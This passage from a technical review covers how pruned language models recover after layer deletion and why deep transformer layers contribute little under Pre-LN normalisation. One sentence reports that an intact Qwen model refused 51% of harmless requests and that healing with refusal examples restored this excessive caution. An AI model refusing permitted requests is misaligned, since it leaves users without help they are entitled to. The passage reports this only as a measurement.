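The patch did almost as well as the adapters on Llama. It did slightly worse than no healing on Vicuna, an older chat model built on Llama-2, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 44 to 71. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the layers deleted from Vicuna computed something too complex for a formula that treats each token separately. Fitting the patches on text from a different domain did not remove such losses.

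The choice of which layers to delete also affects how much there is to repair. When Bahri and colleagues deleted the Llama layers whose individual removal raised perplexity least, accuracy was already 61.2% without healing, and the patch added only one point. The gain of almost 16 points in the table is therefore partly due to a poor choice of layers.

All these tests use likelihood scoring. Dhoka and colleagues, who tested their four small models mostly on writing, tried another training-free linear patch. The patch restored some of the models' function calling and structured output, but on all four models it did clearly worse than a short training run.

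### Training on the intact model's own answers

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models, then trained them further on the intact models' answers to about 90,000 prompts from the Dolci collection. The table shows average retention when the layers were chosen by Block Influence, for seven multiple-choice tests and four that require written answers (GSM8K, two programming tests and XSum).

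| Model | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 47% |

Guessing inflates the retention figures in the first column. Correcting each of Llama's seven multiple-choice scores for this lowers its average retention from 90% to about 76%. Much of that drop comes from OpenBookQA, a four-option science test on which even the intact model scored only 34%. Without OpenBookQA, the corrected average is about 86%. The gap between choosing answers and writing them is therefore smaller than in the table, but the correction doesn't eliminate it.

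Training on the intact model's own answers worked better than training on the answers supplied with the prompts. On the same Dolci prompts, it raised Llama's retention on written tasks from 32% to 63%, but on multiple choice only from 88% to 90%. Over half of the gain on written tasks came from XSum, where retention rose from 7% to 75%, but retention on GSM8K also rose, from 47% to 76%. One likely reason is that the supplied answers have a different style, so the model has to change how it writes while it repairs the damage. The paper also reports a 26-point gain on multiple choice with prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. That comparison is less reliable because the lower figure comes from another team's experiments.

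More targeted training did not close the gap either. Shrestha and colleagues had each intact model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of the shortened model for two passes over the roughly 54,000 resulting examples.

| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K before healing | Best after healing | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
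| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 of 28 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

This setting wasn't better for every model, though Shrestha and colleagues describe it as more favourable than their main one because the training data matches the test and every weight can change. In the main experiment, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K with adapters and general prompts, and Mistral kept about 40% of its intact score, against 25% here. The table therefore doesn't show the most that retraining can recover. Training all the weights on narrow data may damage abilities the models need to solve the problems, and they might have done better with broader data or a different learning rate.

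Reinforcement learning, applied after healing on the intact model's answers, raised the scores further. The model writes solutions to GSM8K problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions like those that reached the right answer more likely. Qwen's retention on GSM8K rose from 33% to 42%. Mistral's rose from about 40% to 61%, stayed near that level for 1,500 training steps, then fell sharply as training continued.

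Healing also only partly restored accuracy on the single-digit arithmetic questions, and most models stayed well below their intact accuracy. Llama came closest, at about 50% compared with 60% when intact. The healed models still wrote programs with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables. These errors were more common when the models had to write the whole program from a description than when the prompt supplied the first line.

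Removing fewer layers leaves less performance to restore. After two layers were removed, Qwen and Llama kept roughly 85–90% of their original performance and ran 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers raised speed to about 1.3 times the original.

### A million tokens, or four and a half million

Dhoka and colleagues tested how much it helps to train for longer. They used six sets of prompts, one for each of five written abilities and one general set. The intact model wrote the answers, and the team kept those that showed the relevant skill, such as a correct solution or valid JSON. Training on 1 million tokens takes only a few hundred weight updates, and some runs used a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

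The table shows the share of the intact model's score that the pruned model reached before healing, after 1 million tokens of healing and after 4.48 million, with the tokens split equally between the six sets.

| Model | Function calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 → 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.07 → 0.38 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.21 → 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 → 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.15 → 0.34 |
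| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 → 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.02 → 0.21 → 0.37 |

Function calling and mathematics had both almost vanished, but function calling returned quickly in three of the four models, while mathematics returned slowly in all of them. This difference fits the earlier finding that many failed function calls were errors in form. A model can relearn to close its brackets from a few hundred examples, but GSM8K also requires correct arithmetic. More training lowered SmolLM2's function-calling score from 0.93 to 0.77.

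Some scores rose above the intact model's. Llama's structured-output score reached 1.49 times its original value after training on 1 million tokens, so the training taught it a format it had never handled well. Dhoka and colleagues cap such values at 1 in their averages. Their training sets closely resemble the tests (the mathematics prompts are the GSM8K training problems), and they warn that recovery on other tasks may be smaller.

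Which behaviors returned also depended on the training text. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Healing with refusal examples restored this excessive caution, and the model refused 59% of harmless requests after 1 million tokens. Without those examples, the healed model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

The choice of which weights to train mattered about as much as the choice of data. With the same 1 million tokens of text, training the last three layers in full worked as well in Llama as adding adapters to every layer, but in the other three models it gave average retention 0.05 to 0.18 lower than adapters did. Bahri and colleagues also found that adapters across the whole model gave higher accuracy than training the output step and the last three remaining layers in all four models in their table, although the difference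 was under a point in the smallest. One possible explanation is that deleting layers changes the input to every later layer, and training only a few of them leaves the rest processing vectors unlike those they were trained on.

Dhoka and colleagues also tried using 21 short trial runs, totaling 3.48 million tokens, to plan the mix of training text. Spending those tokens on longer training with the equal mix worked as well or better in every model. The trial runs were too short to show whether an ability was recovering slowly or not at all.

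### Does the loss return to where it was?

If damage shrinks predictably with training, a formula could show how much healing is worthwhile. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P2 Law*, propose one:

L = L₀ + (1/ρ)^γ · (1/N₀)^δ · (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E)

L is the next-token loss after healing, L₀ the intact model's loss, ρ the fraction of the model removed, N₀ its original number of parameters and D the number of healing tokens. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. The extra loss must be zero when nothing is removed, so γ must be negative, and the extra loss then grows with ρ.

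Only the term D_C/D^β depends on the amount of healing. If β were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, using four times as many tokens would halve that term. Halving it again would take another fourfold increase, which is why the loss falls quickly at first and then flattens. The other two terms in the bracket remain even with unlimited tokens, so the formula allows for damage that training never removes.

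Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, after removing 15% to 34% of each model and training all the remaining weights on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. For depth pruning, the formula explained about 97% of the variation in loss. It also predicted the loss in the last fifth of each training run from the first four fifths, and the loss after larger cuts from the loss after smaller ones. It failed to predict the loss of larger models from smaller ones, doing worse than if it had predicted the average loss every time, but it still gave a good estimate of how steeply the loss would fall.

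The formula is therefore useful for deciding when to stop training a model of a size already measured. It is poor evidence that deletion does permanent damage, because runs of up to 1 billion tokens are too short to establish where the curve would end after 100 billion. It also describes only loss, and in Gromov and colleagues' experiments, loss rose smoothly even where MMLU accuracy dropped suddenly.

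### Half the layers and 94 billion tokens

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) used much longer healing. They removed 16 consecutive layers from the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B to make a public model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth. Because they had no access to the original training data, they first trained the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data to make it a better teacher. They then distilled it into the shortened model over 94 billion tokens, matching only the output probabilities. The earlier Minitron paper had advised matching intermediate vectors too after a large cut in depth.

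The table shows their own measurements. The base versions have no training to follow instructions, and the aligned versions do.

| Test | Minitron base | Llama base | Minitron aligned | Llama aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.7 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| GSM8K | 16.8 | 48.6 | 71.1 | 83.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 30.7 | 42.3 | 60.3 | 72.8 |

After distillation alone, the shortened model kept 84% of its margin over guessing on MMLU but only 35% of its GSM8K score. A second version with the same number of parameters and the same training kept all 32 layers but made each one narrower, and it scored 41.2 on GSM8K. The loss in mathematics therefore came mostly from removing layers rather than from the smaller size.

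Alignment reduced the gap. The model was trained on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and then went through two rounds of preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers. Its GSM8K score rose to 71.1, or 85% of the score of Llama's aligned version. Llama's version was trained differently, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the missing layers. The narrower model still scored higher after the same alignment, at 79.8.

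Shrestha and colleagues took the released model, which had been distilled but not aligned, trained it further on the intact model's answers to the Dolci prompts, and retested it. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on a stricter version of the programming test. They report these scores as 49% and 34% of the original performance. The 49% is relative to the base model's score of 48.6%, although the base model had not received the extra instruction training that the retested model had. The figure would be 30% if compared with the instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 79.3%.

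They treat the retest as only suggestive because it differs from their own experiments in the share of layers removed, how those layers were chosen and the training. They also acknowledge that the developers got much better results with alignment. The two sets of results are compatible, since distillation on 94 billion tokens did not restore mathematical ability but later training on mathematics brought much of it back. Sixteen layers are therefore enough to solve most GSM8K problems.

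On a test of single-digit arithmetic, Llama's base model answered 58% of the questions correctly and the shortened model 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Shrestha and colleagues report that the shortened model failed to recover on this test even after the distillation and their own training. They regard errors on this test as a lower limit on the damage to harder mathematics. But a model that scores near chance on this test can still solve nearly a quarter of GSM8K's word problems. Writing down intermediate results may let a shallow model compensate for part of the damage.

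### Reconnected or learned again?

An ability can return after further training because the remaining layers still contained it and training repaired their inputs, or because training taught the model a new way to do the task. Both can happen in the same model, and the final score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The linear patch fits a linear function to the updates a deleted layer made on ordinary web text, and changes no other weights. It can learn so little that the abilities it restores must depend mostly on computation that survived the deletion. In Bahri and colleagues' experiments, it achieved 94% of the adapters' gain on Llama, 73% on Qwen1.5-7B and about half on Qwen2-1.5B. It achieved none of the gain on Vicuna, so the adapters repaired something more complicated there.

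Another way to test whether an ability survived deletion is to train the model on text that doesn't teach it. Shrestha and colleagues healed Llama on its intact version's answers to the Alpaca prompts, which contain little mathematics. It reached 57.4% on GSM8K, whereas a similar cut had left it at 0.9% before healing. About 50,000 general instructions can hardly teach a model to solve word problems, so most of the method must have survived in the remaining layers. But after healing on the same prompts, Mistral kept only 10% of its GSM8K score and Gemma 7%. The Dolci prompts, which Shrestha and colleagues chose with reasoning in mind, raised these figures to 40% and 26%. Recovery in those two models seems to depend much more on practice with the task itself.

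A third comparison is with a shallow model trained from random weights. If that model does as well after the same training, the inherited weights contributed little. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made this comparison using the Llama-3.1-8B architecture. They trained a full-sized model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its layers, and trained the remaining layers on 50 billion more. They then trained 16-layer models of the same shape from random weights, and averaged accuracy over eight tests.

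| Starting point of the 16-layer model | Tokens it trained on | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers kept from the full model | 50 billion | 64.4% | 9.41 |
| Random weights | the same 50 billion | 60.7% | 10.77 |
| Random weights | 250 billion | 66.2% | 9.01 |

With equal training, the model with inherited layers scored 3.7 points higher than a randomly initialized one. This advantage shrank with longer training. It also shrank as more layers were removed, and nearly vanished for a model cut to two layers. The randomly initialized model scored higher when it was trained on as many tokens as the full model and its shortened version had used combined. So after tens of billions of tokens of further training, a shortened model could have learned much of what it can do on these tests from that training alone.

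This doesn't apply to short healing runs. A model with random weights can't learn to write fluent English, let alone call functions correctly, from the 1 million tokens that Dhoka and colleagues used, so their models must have relied on what their remaining layers had learned before. Xu and colleagues' parent model was also trained less thoroughly than the released Llama, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so inheriting the released model's layers may help more. Sreenivas and colleagues found that pruned weights were a much better starting point for distillation than random ones.

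Reconnection therefore explains most of the recovery after short healing, at least in models like Llama, while new learning contributes more as training gets longer or closer to the test. The deciding comparison for mathematics after a large cut is still missing, because Xu and colleagues tested no written mathematics. That comparison would put a 16-layer model with random weights through Minitron's 94 billion tokens of distillation and the same alignment. If this model matched Minitron's score of about 71% on GSM8K, the later training would explain Minitron's result. A far lower score would show that the inherited layers mattered. Giving the intact Llama the same alignment would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the missing layers rather than the difference in training.

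## Why do deep layers change the representation so little?

Deep layers rotate the residual stream less than shallow ones partly because the stream's norm is larger by the time it reaches them. A simple model shows how much of the difference this growth alone can explain.

### Equal updates, shrinking turns

Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and ignore the token's starting vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so the squared lengths add up. After ℓ layers the stream has a squared length of about ℓ and a length of about √ℓ, a result that Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, also derive. The next update is at right angles to the stream and turns it by

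θ = arctan(1/√ℓ)

| Layers passed | Length of stream | Turn by the next layer | Angular distance | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 14° | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 8 | 7° | 0.04 | 0.008 |

All the layers contribute equally in this model. If it has 65 layers, removing any one update from the final sum rotates the result by the same 7 degrees, but Block Influence is about fourteen times higher for the fifth layer than for the last.

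Runs of layers show the same bias. The angle between the stream after ℓ layers and after ℓ + n layers has a cosine of √(ℓ/(ℓ + n)), so for a fixed n the angle shrinks as ℓ grows. In a 32-layer version, layers 9 to 16 rotate the stream by 45 degrees, and layers 25 to 32 rotate it by 30. A method that deletes the run with the smallest angular distance would always choose the deepest layers in this model, although they matter no more than the others. A fairer score would compare each layer's rotation with the rotation expected at its depth.

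This geometry can explain why deep layers get low scores. But in Gromov and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B, deleting deep layers also did less harm than deleting shallow or random ones, and that result needs a further explanation because it doesn't depend on what an angle means.

The assumptions of equal lengths and independent directions also both fail in real models. Franke and colleagues point out that a layer can overwrite what the stream holds only if its update is about as long as the stream, so training may favour longer updates at greater depth. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they found that the stream grew longer with depth, and they think learned scaling factors in the normalisation produce the larger updates. In *Void in Language Models*, Shemiranifar (2025) found that the stream's length also generally rises with depth in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that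 middle layers add least to it. Late layers that write longer updates change the stream's direction more than the table suggests.

Positively correlated updates make the stream grow faster, so each new layer turns it less. If every pair of updates had a cosine similarity of 0.1, the stream would be 21.6 long after 64 layers, instead of 8 with uncorrelated updates, and the next layer would turn it by only 2.5 degrees. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a theory of how signals grow and shrink across layers by assuming that a layer's output is uncorrelated with the stream, but it reports some correlation in practice.

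### Normalisation before or after the addition

Pre-LN is the name for the design of most current models, which normalise before each part of a layer, and Post-LN is the name for the original transformer's, which normalises after each addition. Writing LN for normalisation and F for either part of a layer, the two are:

Pre-LN: x + F(LN(x))

Post-LN: LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN lets the stream grow. Post-LN resets the stream to the same length after every addition, so an update of a given length turns it by the same amount at any depth. But resetting the length also shrinks earlier contributions. If each update is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, normalisation divides both by √2, and ten such steps shrink a contribution to 1/32 of its length. Post-LN also passes the training signal back through a normalisation at every step, which can make the signal vanish or explode. Pre-LN avoids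 this because the signal can also travel back along the unnormalised stream, which is why it replaced Post-LN in large models.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of deep layers to Pre-LN. They deleted layers one at a time from Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-13B and DeepSeek-7B and found that many layers beyond the 18th had little effect on MMLU scores. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's layers are at an angular distance below 0.2 from the layer before, which they also treat as a sign of redundancy. But in the model of equal updates, every layer from the third onwards falls below 0.2, so a distance that small doesn't show that a layer does little.

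Their theoretical argument concerns the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input, which measures how a small change in the input carries through. For a Pre-LN layer, the derivative is the identity matrix, which passes changes through untouched, plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows. They assume that inputs and weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, and bound the size of the derivative across the whole stack by a product over layers:

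∏ (1 + A/σ(ℓ) + B/σ(ℓ)²)

Here A and B are constants, and σ(ℓ)² is the variance of the numbers in the stream at layer ℓ, which is proportional to the stream's squared length when their mean is zero. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed limit at any depth. Sun and colleagues conclude that very deep layers behave almost like the identity. Plots of the derivative in Llama-2-7B support this, since the off-diagonal entries shrink with depth.

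A layer whose derivative is close to the identity can still affect the model's predictions. For example, a layer that added the same vector to every input would have a derivative of exactly the identity, but it could change every prediction.

The exponential growth is also doubtful. The paper proves only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. Its formula multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer. If the omitted constants are the same across layers, σ rises by a roughly fixed amount per layer, so the variance grows roughly with the square of depth and the product above grows without limit. Exponential growth alone wouldn't explain small turns either. If updates at right angles to the stream doubled its squared length at every layer, each layer would turn it by 45 degrees. Small turns with exponential growth require updates that point mostly along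 the stream.

Some experiments support the more modest claim that a long residual stream vector dilutes each layer's update. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) normalised the token's starting vector in a Pre-LN model with 1.3 billion parameters, which raised its length from about 2 to about 45. Early updates then had to turn a much longer vector, and perplexity worsened by 0.4. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models were trained at a fixed width, deeper ones had a higher final variance and their layers were less effective. Simple accumulation would also produce this pattern, because each layer supplies a smaller share of a longer sum.

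### Dividing by the square root of depth

Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ:

LN(x(ℓ)) / √ℓ

Layer 16 therefore receives a vector a quarter as long as usual. In a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, this scaling cut the variance after the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with 1 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

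In the smaller models, an older technique that shrinks some of the initial weights according to the model's depth achieved part of the same improvement as LayerNorm Scaling. It lowered perplexity to 26.04 at 130 million parameters, about 70% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, and achieved about 60% of the improvement at 250 million. In a separate comparison at 1 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling clearly outperformed a related technique, with a perplexity of 17.28 against 19.30.

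The scaling doesn't obviously make deep layers contribute more, because with the weights unchanged, a shorter input produces a shorter update. If the updates in the simple model have length 1/√ℓ instead of 1, the stream's length is only 2.2 after 64 layers, but the next layer turns it by about 3 degrees, less than half as much as without scaling. Deep layers can gain influence only if training enlarges their weights enough to compensate.

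*IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, adopts the scaling to rebalance the layers' contributions. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested the scaling independently and found no sign that it does so. Its models had 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. The scaling lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.18 to 2.16, but the larger model's loss was 1.97 with it and 1.96 without. In both sizes, the scaled model settled on its predictions at an earlier layer than the standard one. On reasoning, the scaled 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the standard one on synthetic tasks (44.4% against 34.8%) but lower on mathematical word problems (11.0% against 13.8%).

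The two teams trained on very different amounts of text, and their standard models also differed, so it's unclear why only one found a large benefit. Kapl and colleagues' results do show that lowering the variance is not enough to make a model use its late layers more. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes a replacement for Pre-LN that, under suitable settings, has an even lower variance than LayerNorm Scaling, but it too may not make a model use its late layers more.

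Results from very deep models are another reason for caution. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, all trained with the same learning rate. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The paper's own method did best, but the 512-layer results come from one run per method.

### Similarity without training

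If poor training made deep layers so similar, a model with random weights should look different. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, made this comparison with a measure that can be written as

D = L² / Σ s(ℓ, m)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of the L layers, including each layer paired with itself. The similarity s compares how two layers arrange the same 10,000 passages, and lies between 0 and 1. D equals L if every layer's state is similar only to itself, and 1 if all of them are alike.

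The measure has a surprisingly low value for perfectly distinct updates. If all updates have the same spread and none correlates with another, the similarity between an earlier depth ℓ and a later depth m is ℓ/m. (This is the square of the cosine in the simple model.) The similarities then add up to L(L + 1)/2, which gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

For 32 layers this is 1.94, so a model in which every layer added something new would appear to have an effective depth below 2. Despite its name, D measures how varied the accumulated states are, not how many layers add something new.

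Of the 16 models Gahtan and colleagues measured, 15 fell 20% to 44% below this reference. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below it once the researchers reduced the influence of tokens with unusually long vectors. Most of the shortfall came from correlated updates rather than from unequal update sizes or the starting vector.

In nine models, D divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the trained version and an untrained version with random weights. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than from a failure of training.

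The difference of 0.018 looks small because it has been divided by the number of layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, training lowered D from about 1.5 with random weights to about 1.1. That covers much of the range between the lowest possible value, 1, and the reference, 1.92. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raised D from about 1.1 to about 1.5.

Even so, the untrained models undermine any argument from similarity alone, since their deep layers look similar without having been trained badly. The comparison also can't show that trained deep layers do useful work, because an untrained model gets almost the same score while doing nothing useful at any depth. Gahtan and colleagues themselves warn against reading a low value as evidence of unused depth.

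In a 12-layer model, they also tried weakening the stream that each layer passes on. Small reductions did not change D relative to depth, and the only reductions that raised it substantially also disrupted training. In that model at least, stable training also required the addition that makes neighbouring states alike.

### Fewer paths for the training signal

Another explanation starts from the gradient, the signal that tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weights. Ahmad, Cao and Yun (2026), in *CascadeFormer*, write the gradient at the input of layer ℓ as a sum over the layers from there to the output:

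g(ℓ) = g(N) + Σ J(k)ᵀ g(k+1), for k from ℓ to N − 1

Here g(N) is the gradient at the output and J(k) is the derivative of layer k's update. Shallow layers have more terms in this sum than deep ones, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that deep layers therefore learn from a less varied signal. The number of terms alone doesn't prove this, because the same gradient equals g(ℓ+1) + J(ℓ)ᵀ g(ℓ+1), which has only two terms. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their count doesn't measure how different the terms are.

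In a 16-layer model with about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, layers with larger gradients during training tended to raise perplexity more when deleted (rank correlation 0.62). To test whether gradient size was the cause, the researchers rescaled the gradients of all layers to the same length, which made deep layers less important rather than more. This fits the paper's claim that the problem lies in what the gradient contains, although common optimisers already compensate for much of the difference in size.

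In the opposite test, they ran each of the last four layers of an 8-layer model two to five times in a row with shared weights. By their count, this raised the number of gradient terms for those layers from 2–5 to 20–33. These last four layers became more important than the first four. But a repeated layer also performs several times as much computation, so if the deletion removed all the repeats, it would probably do more damage regardless of the gradient. Repeating the forward computation while blocking the extra gradient paths would separate the two explanations.

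Ahmad and colleagues also made the layers narrower towards the output. With the same training computation, their model had perplexity comparable to a uniform model's and responded 8.6% faster. Deep layers may therefore need less capacity, at least at this scale.

### Deleting layers from models with other normalisation

If Pre-LN makes deep layers weak, deleting them should do more harm in models trained with other normalisation. Sun and colleagues tested this on 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. They removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on an easy set of school science questions. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first caused negligible loss of accuracy. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers did little damage and deep layers were critical, as expected if normalisation makes early contributions fade. LayerNorm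 Scaling spread the damage more evenly and made the deeper layers more important.

They also report that with scaling, most layers were at an angular distance above 0.6 from their neighbours. If this is ordinary angular distance, the angle is more than 108 degrees, which an update can produce only if it is longer than the stream and points against it. That is hard to believe, so the deletion results are better evidence.

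The Post-LN model needed its deep layers but performed slightly worse than the Pre-LN model, with a perplexity of 26.95 compared with 26.73. Post-LN training failed at 250 million parameters and above. Li and colleagues found a larger gap at 1.3 billion parameters, with perplexities of 12.61 for Post-LN and 11.21 for Pre-LN at a low learning rate. Post-LN training diverged at a higher rate.

SiameseNorm combines the two designs by keeping two residual streams. Each layer reads both and adds its output to both, but only one is normalised after the addition. The other preserves the direct path for gradients. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then deleted single layers and measured the loss on web text. Deleting a layer consistently raised the loss more in the SiameseNorm model than in the Pre-LN model. The intact SiameseNorm model also performed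 better than the intact Pre-LN model. Its perplexity was 10.43 against 10.84, and its average score on seven tests was 53.5% against 51.9%.

So a model can depend more on its layers and perform better, but this doesn't show that better use of deep layers caused the improvement. Li and colleagues also trained models of about 390 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower.

| Layers | Pre-LN perplexity | SiameseNorm perplexity | Difference |
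|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.47 | 16.15 | 1.32 |
| 17 | 17.23 | 15.69 | 1.54 |
| 33 | 17.29 | 15.64 | 1.65 |
| 80 | 18.02 | 15.98 | 2.04 |

SiameseNorm's advantage grows with depth, as expected if it makes deep layers more useful. But about two thirds of the advantage at 80 layers is already present at 10, where there are few deep layers to improve. SiameseNorm also arranges normalisation differently inside attention, which may help at any depth.

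Post-LN may be easier to repair than these failures suggest. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) attribute its instability to how it carries the stream from layer to layer. They replace this with a connection modelled on Highway networks, an older design that controls how much of the input passes through. Their models trained at more than 1,000 layers and outperformed Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

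The strongest evidence that Pre-LN isn't the whole cause comes from models that keep it. Kapl and colleagues grew models during training by starting with a shallow one and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers until it reached full depth. Skipping late layers hurt accuracy more in these grown models than in a standard model trained at full depth from the start. On one synthetic reasoning task, the standard 24-layer model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

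For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best growing method tested gave the same next-token loss as standard training, 1.96. It used 23% less compute and scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for standard training. Pre-LN therefore allows late layers to contribute little but doesn't force them to, and a model can depend more on those layers without predicting text any better.

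## Are the deep layers idle, duplicated or still needed?

A test score can stay the same after a layer is deleted for four main reasons. The layer may have no effect on the model's predictions. Another layer may do the same work. Later layers may compensate by changing their outputs. Or the layer may do something that the test doesn't require.

### What each explanation predicts

A single deletion can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the right token's score leads by at least 1, and two of its layers, P and Q, add to that lead as follows.

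| Explanation | P adds | Q adds | Lead without P | Lead without Q | Lead without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P does nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q duplicates P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Q compensates for P | 2 | 0, or 2 if P is missing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The test doesn't need P | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without P, the lead is 2 in every row, so the answer stays right. Deleting only Q gives a different result in the two middle rows than in the others, and deleting both layers reduces the lead to 0 in every row. To tell duplication from compensation, researchers also have to measure whether Q's contribution rises when P is missing. They need a different test to tell an idle layer from one that just isn't needed for this test.

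In a mixed case, ten layers might each add 0.4 to the lead. Removing one would still leave a lead of 3.6, even though none is idle or has to be a copy of another.

### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

To find out how much later layers depend on an earlier one, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time and compared each later layer's update with the one it makes in the intact model. For a later layer m, their measure is

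|u(m) − ū(m)| / |u(m)|

where u(m) is the update in the intact model and ū(m) the update after the skip. A value of 0 means that the layer adds exactly what it did before. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a layer might matter only on rare occasions. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-70B and ten GSM8K problems.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the updates made by later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed next-token probabilities about as much. The late layers are therefore not idle, and they seem to work largely independently of one another. However, the comparison of probabilities also uses the largest change over all tokens, so a layer that matters for one token in a hundred could look as important as one that matters for all of them.

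In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly affected the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because an altered vector can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and deeper layers have fewer layers above them. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, whereas the measured effect dropped near the middle.

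This experiment used fixed text, but when a model writes its own answer, a late layer can still affect later tokens by changing which token the model picks.

Three other measurements changed at about the same depth. Predictions read from intermediate layers with a lens started to approach the final ones near the middle of the stack. The cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream was mostly negative in the first half, where updates tend to cancel part of the stream, and positive in the second half, where they tend to strengthen it. Updates also became much smaller relative to the stream. The stream's growth under Pre-LN explains some of that drop, but growth alone would produce a smooth decline.

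Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes few intermediate results for later use. This fits the fourth explanation for multiple-choice tests, since likelihood scoring depends only on how the options rank. It also fits the finding by Gromov and colleagues that next-token loss rose steadily while MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

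### Do harder questions use more layers?

A layer can use an intermediate result only if an earlier layer has computed it. To name the capital of the country where a singer was born, a model that answers without writing anything down has to find the country first. Questions with more steps should therefore make more use of deep layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

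Here e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on the later layers' updates at future tokens. If three layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (3 + 4 + 3) / 6, or about 1.7. If the effects were equal, the score would be 2. It rises as deeper layers account for more of the total effect.

They computed the score on MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of steps, and on MATH, which sorts its problems by difficulty, using 20 examples for each level. The score didn't rise with the number of steps or the difficulty. In another test, they replaced one token's vector at a chosen depth with an uninformative average. In the arithmetic example they show from Llama-3.1-8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and later steps of the calculation didn't rely on deeper layers than earlier steps. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

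This is evidence against the idea that deep layers solve the later steps of hard problems, but it isn't conclusive. A difficult MATH problem differs from an easy one mostly in needing a longer written solution, and each token in that solution may be no harder to predict. The depth score also averages over everything a layer does. If most of a layer's influence comes from ordinary language processing, an extra step of reasoning might hardly change the average.

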